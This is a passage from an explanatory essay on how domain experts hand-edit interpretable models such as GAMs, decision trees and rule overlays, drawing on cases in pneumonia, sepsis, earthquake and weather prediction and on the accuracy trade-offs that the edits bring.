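Revising the model itself answers much of this objection, because the doctor doesn't have to choose between a faithful explanation and one she can use. If her tree makes the predictions, removing postcode from the tree also removes it from the decision. She can see any loss of accuracy in the tree's results and decide whether to accept it.

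The answer fails if a network makes the predictions and the user edits only a tree fitted to it, as in CoExplain. The network could still use an attribute that the displayed tree leaves out. To rule this out, a designer would have to remove the attribute from the network's inputs or let the tree make the predictions.

A decision tree can mislead readers even when it makes the predictions itself. It may omit postcode but test a patient's type of insurance, which can carry much of the same information. Because many near-best trees make identical predictions, a developer could move a questionable test from the top of a tree to the bottom, often without changing any prediction. The tree would still show the rules it actually uses, but a reader who assumed that the first test mattered most would get the wrong impression.

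A familiar structure might even make an incompatible update harder to notice. Suppose the hospital retrains the doctor's tree with a strong penalty on changes to its topology, and the pressure threshold moves from 140 to 170. The boxes are all in the same places, so she may rely on her memory of the tree instead of rereading it. If some of the changed predictions are new errors, she is in the same position as the players whose Marvin began to fail on objects where they had trusted it. A completely rearranged tree would at least have prompted her to reread it. No experiment has compared the two situations. A hospital could reduce the risk by giving her a list with each update of past patients whom the old tree classified correctly and the new one does not.

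## Reports of experts editing models in practice

The best-documented cases of experts revising a fitted model by hand involve GAMs. An expert can redraw one curve of a GAM without changing the others, whereas changing the first test in a decision tree affects everything below it. In the documented cases, experts look at what the model has learned and change the parts that seem wrong, without a penalty term and usually without a written reference model.

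### Redrawing a curve

GAM Changer is a free program for making such changes on screen, which Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability, Then What?* A GAM of this kind stores each curve as a series of short flat steps. The user selects a stretch of the curve and picks a tool:

- Align gives every selected step the score of the step at one end.
- Interpolate draws a straight line from one end to the other.
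- Monotonicity makes the stretch only rise or only fall.
- Delete sets the scores to zero, so the attribute no longer raises or lowers the prediction there.

The monotonicity tool changes the curve as little as possible. When a step that should be higher than its neighbour is lower, the tool sets both steps to their average, weighted by the number of patients in each. If three steps score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and contain 10, 10 and 30 patients, the new scores are 0.2, 0.35 and 0.35.

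After each edit, the program recalculates accuracy for all cases, for the cases in the selected stretch, or for a subgroup such as women. It also shows how the affected patients differ from the rest and keeps a history so users can undo changes.

The local figures matter because an edit to part of one curve barely affects overall accuracy. One model that Wang and colleagues edited predicts death from pneumonia. It was fitted to the records of 14,199 patients and had an AUC of 0.853. Its risk curve for age dropped sharply after 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. A physician on the team saw no good evidence that patients over 100 were at lower risk, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. Accuracy on a sample of 5,000 patients fell by 0.0004, a net loss of two correct predictions. But the edit affected only 28 people in the sample, so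 accuracy among them fell by about seven percentage points. The program also showed that this group was disproportionately female.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The same model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients, a pattern Rich Caruana and colleagues had pointed out in 2015. The likely reason is that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma get earlier and more intensive care, so more of them survive. The pattern may describe the records accurately, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might send home patients whose survival depended on being admitted.

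Wang and colleagues used the delete tool to remove the effect of asthma, which gives patients with asthma an average risk, other things being equal. They call this edit conservative because the risk should arguably be above average.

An edit can make a model worse at predicting recorded outcomes but better at guiding decisions. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they get prompt intensive care, but 15% would die if the hospital sent them home. The original model predicts 5%, and the edited one predicts 11%, the average for all patients. The original matches the recorded death rate, while the edited model is six points too high. But a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without admission, which the edited model underestimates by four points and the original by ten.

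The test data can't show the improvement because they include few or no asthma patients whom the hospital sent home. A simple accuracy figure might not show the loss either, since the model wouldn't predict death at a risk of either 5% or 11%. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the asthma edit. The records also don't show that "average" is the right risk, which would take evidence about how asthma patients fare with ordinary care.

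Dropping asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable than editing the finished model. If another attribute, such as a breathing symptom, is common among asthma patients, its curve could pick up part of the misleading effect during retraining. Editing leaves the other curves unchanged, but any of the effect already in them remains.

However, a drop in measured accuracy doesn't prove that an edit was wise, because a mistaken edit lowers accuracy too, and the expert who made it can also say that the data are misleading. The asthma edit is convincing because there is a specific explanation of how treatment distorted the records.

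### Edits that express a preference for safety

A physician on the team also edited a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model used records of 26,564 children and had an AUC of 0.865. It was trained to predict whether a child was treated for sepsis, so it learned partly from doctors' past decisions.

The temperature curve had a peak at about 96°F, which made a child at 96°F seem at greater risk than one at 95°F. The physician knew of no reason for this and smoothed it out. A dip between 103°F and 104°F might have reflected doctors waiting to see whether medicine brought the fever down. The physician flattened it so that those children wouldn't seem healthier than they were. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said.

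For breathing rate, the team made the curve rise steadily above the normal range but rejected a straight line, which would have erased a plateau. A general rule favoring smoother curves would also have removed the plateau. It probably contained real information, because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe moderately fast without having sepsis.

The physician's blood pressure edits depended on value judgments as well as knowledge. Predicted risk fell at very low readings, most of which were probably measurement errors. The physician raised the predicted risk there anyway, preferring false alarms to missed cases, and kept a suspicious rise at very high readings for the same reason. Wang and colleagues note that they might edit a prostate cancer model in the opposite direction, because false alarms do more harm in that setting.

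They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it, but report no AUC after the edits. The editors also belonged to the team that built the tool. The two cases show that physicians can find and remove implausible patterns, but not how much the full set of edits reduces accuracy or whether patients benefit.

### Two recent cases with results before and after

In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) edited a GAM that predicts where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. Their data covered 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake.

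The model had learned that very shallow groundwater makes sliding less likely, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had groundwater less than 0.7 metres down, and just two of them had slid. Soil type probably explained why the others held, but the model had no data on soil. Hsiao and colleagues replaced the curves for groundwater and shaking with smooth ones that move in the expected direction, and used a single step for distance to the nearest river. They also replaced parts of the pairwise terms for these attributes.

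Test accuracy fell from 80% to 75%, and AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80. Across about 1,094 test sites, the edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 others wrong, so prediction similarity was 85%. Hsiao and colleagues call the loss acceptable, but always predicting "no slide" would be right at 58% of the sites in the full dataset, and the edits removed more than a fifth of the model's advantage over that baseline.

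One site, 90 metres from a river and strongly shaken, did not slide. The original model predicted this correctly because it treated the combination of a nearby river and strong shaking as protective. The edited model wrongly predicted a slide, though for a physically sensible reason. The edited model may well do better in another city with different soil, but this is untested because all the test sites came from the same earthquake. Adding soil data might improve both accuracy and plausibility.

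The editing method may also have caused some of the loss. Hsiao and colleagues built the new pair terms by adding the edited single curves together, but also kept those curves in the model. Where they replaced a pair term, the model therefore counts the effect of strong shaking twice. This could help to explain why false alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of sites while misses hardly changed. They also did not refit the remaining curves around the edited ones, and refitting might have recovered some accuracy. Another way of making the model respect the physics might therefore lose less than 5 points of accuracy.

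Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, edited a GAM for detecting overshooting tops, the domes that rise above a thundercloud and often accompany severe weather. They had no labels for the domes, so they trained the model on labels for convection, the much larger areas of rising air in which domes form. They then edited two curves to turn the convection detector into a dome detector. The table compares the model with the convection labels before and after the edits.

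| Result on 10.7 million test pixels | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 14,959 | 30,755 |
| Misses | 198,196 | 182,400 |
| False alarms | 13,891 | 32,424 |
| Share of convection found | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| Share of detections that were correct | 51.9% | 48.7% |
| Accuracy | 98.02% | 98.00% |

Accuracy is almost uninformative here, because a model that never detected anything would score 98.01%. Even the doubling of hits is hard to interpret, since a perfect dome detector would miss most of the convection pixels. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also judged the model by looking at individual scenes. It found domes correctly in some scenes and confused them with similar clouds in others. Measuring whether the edits helped would require a set of hand-labelled domes.

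They found that performance suffers when people fine-tune the curves too much. They advise making the first edits on the training data, then checking the results on separate data, and never making a major change because of a single image. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, a 2026 paper on running wind farms, likewise proposes fitting the most accurate GAM first and then letting an expert prune or extend it, while acknowledging that this may reduce accuracy.

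### Laying rules over a model

Experts can also change decisions without editing the model. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lender that lowers its minimum age for certain loans from 30 to 26. A model trained on past decisions still rejects a qualified applicant aged 28. The paper's system, an overlay, shows users a rule that approximates the model and lets them edit the rule. When the 28-year-old applies, the overlay changes the input age to 31 and runs the model again.

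A soft overlay uses the model's second answer, so an applicant with a poor credit history may still be refused. A hard overlay uses the edited rule's answer instead. Daly and colleagues tested both on four datasets with simulated users. These users' corrections came from rules fitted to all the data, including the test cases, so they were better informed than a real expert would be. Soft overlays generally improved accuracy between retrainings, but hard overlays did better on tic-tac-toe, where exact rules determine the outcome.

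Overlays did much worse when the rules conflicted with the model. In *FROTE*, Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022) randomly altered rules that described a model. They scored each method on agreement with the altered rules where those applied, and on predictive performance everywhere else. On a breast cancer dataset and a mushroom dataset, hard overlays lowered the combined score (maximum 1) by 0.15 to 0.24. Soft overlays changed it by less than 0.02 in either direction.

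Most of the damage from hard overlays was to cases that the altered rules didn't cover, apparently because of how the overlay is designed. Suppose the original rule approves people over 26 with a master's degree and a high income, and a user adds the condition that they work in sales. The hard overlay then refuses everyone who meets the old conditions but works elsewhere, although the new rule doesn't cover them. Rectification would have left their predictions unchanged.

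Alkan and colleagues' own method, FROTE, changes the training data instead. It relabels cases that contradict the user's rule, generates similar cases that follow it, and retrains the model. This raised the combined score by 0.009 to 0.041 on the same datasets. The score treats agreement with a random rule as success, so it measures how well a method carries out an instruction, not whether the instruction was right. Adding too many generated cases eventually reduced general performance by more than it improved agreement with the rule.

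*AIMEE* (2022) presents a tool that applies this approach by letting users edit a model's rules and see how the retrained model differs. *AIMEE* (2023) reports two user studies with 23 participants, in which people interpreted the rules correctly. Sensible editing requires that understanding, but someone can understand a rule and still change it for the worse. RuleEdit, a system by Lee and Teo, therefore shows the projected change in performance before a user commits to a new threshold. Its projections could easily be wrong, because the data came from only 15 stroke survivors and 10 healthy people.

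### When editors disagree

Wang and colleagues also tried GAM Changer with seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media, using a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the tool 6.14 on average for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment. All had seen implausible patterns in their own models, and many had been required to fix those patterns. Two worked under a rule that requires lenders to explain refusals, so an explanation that makes no sense to an applicant is a problem even if it is accurate. The participants volunteered through a GAM library's online forum, so they were probably more interested in editing than most data scientists.

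The seven participants disagreed about what to edit. In the loan model, the chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income. Five participants thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five removed the rise anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third kept it, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. A hospital or bank could therefore get a different model depending on who edits it, even when the editors agree about the facts.

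An expert's first explanation of a pattern can also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues initially thought that a spike in their brightness curve came from shadows, but when they checked the images, they found that it came from small, low clouds and other dark areas. They examined many more scenes before making the edit, whereas an editor with less time might have acted on the first guess.

None of these studies measured how often experts' edits were mistaken. The researchers chose models with visible faults, and papers about editing tools are more likely to describe faults that experts fixed than good patterns that they removed. The losses in accuracy, from 0.0004 for one stretch of an age curve to five points for the earthquake model, are therefore examples and can't be averaged to estimate a typical loss. There is even less evidence from routine use. The Connecticut hospital that put a stabilised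 model into production used an automatic method, not hand edits. One of the seven data scientists said that removing small bumps and making curves monotonic had improved accuracy in deployment, but gave no figures.
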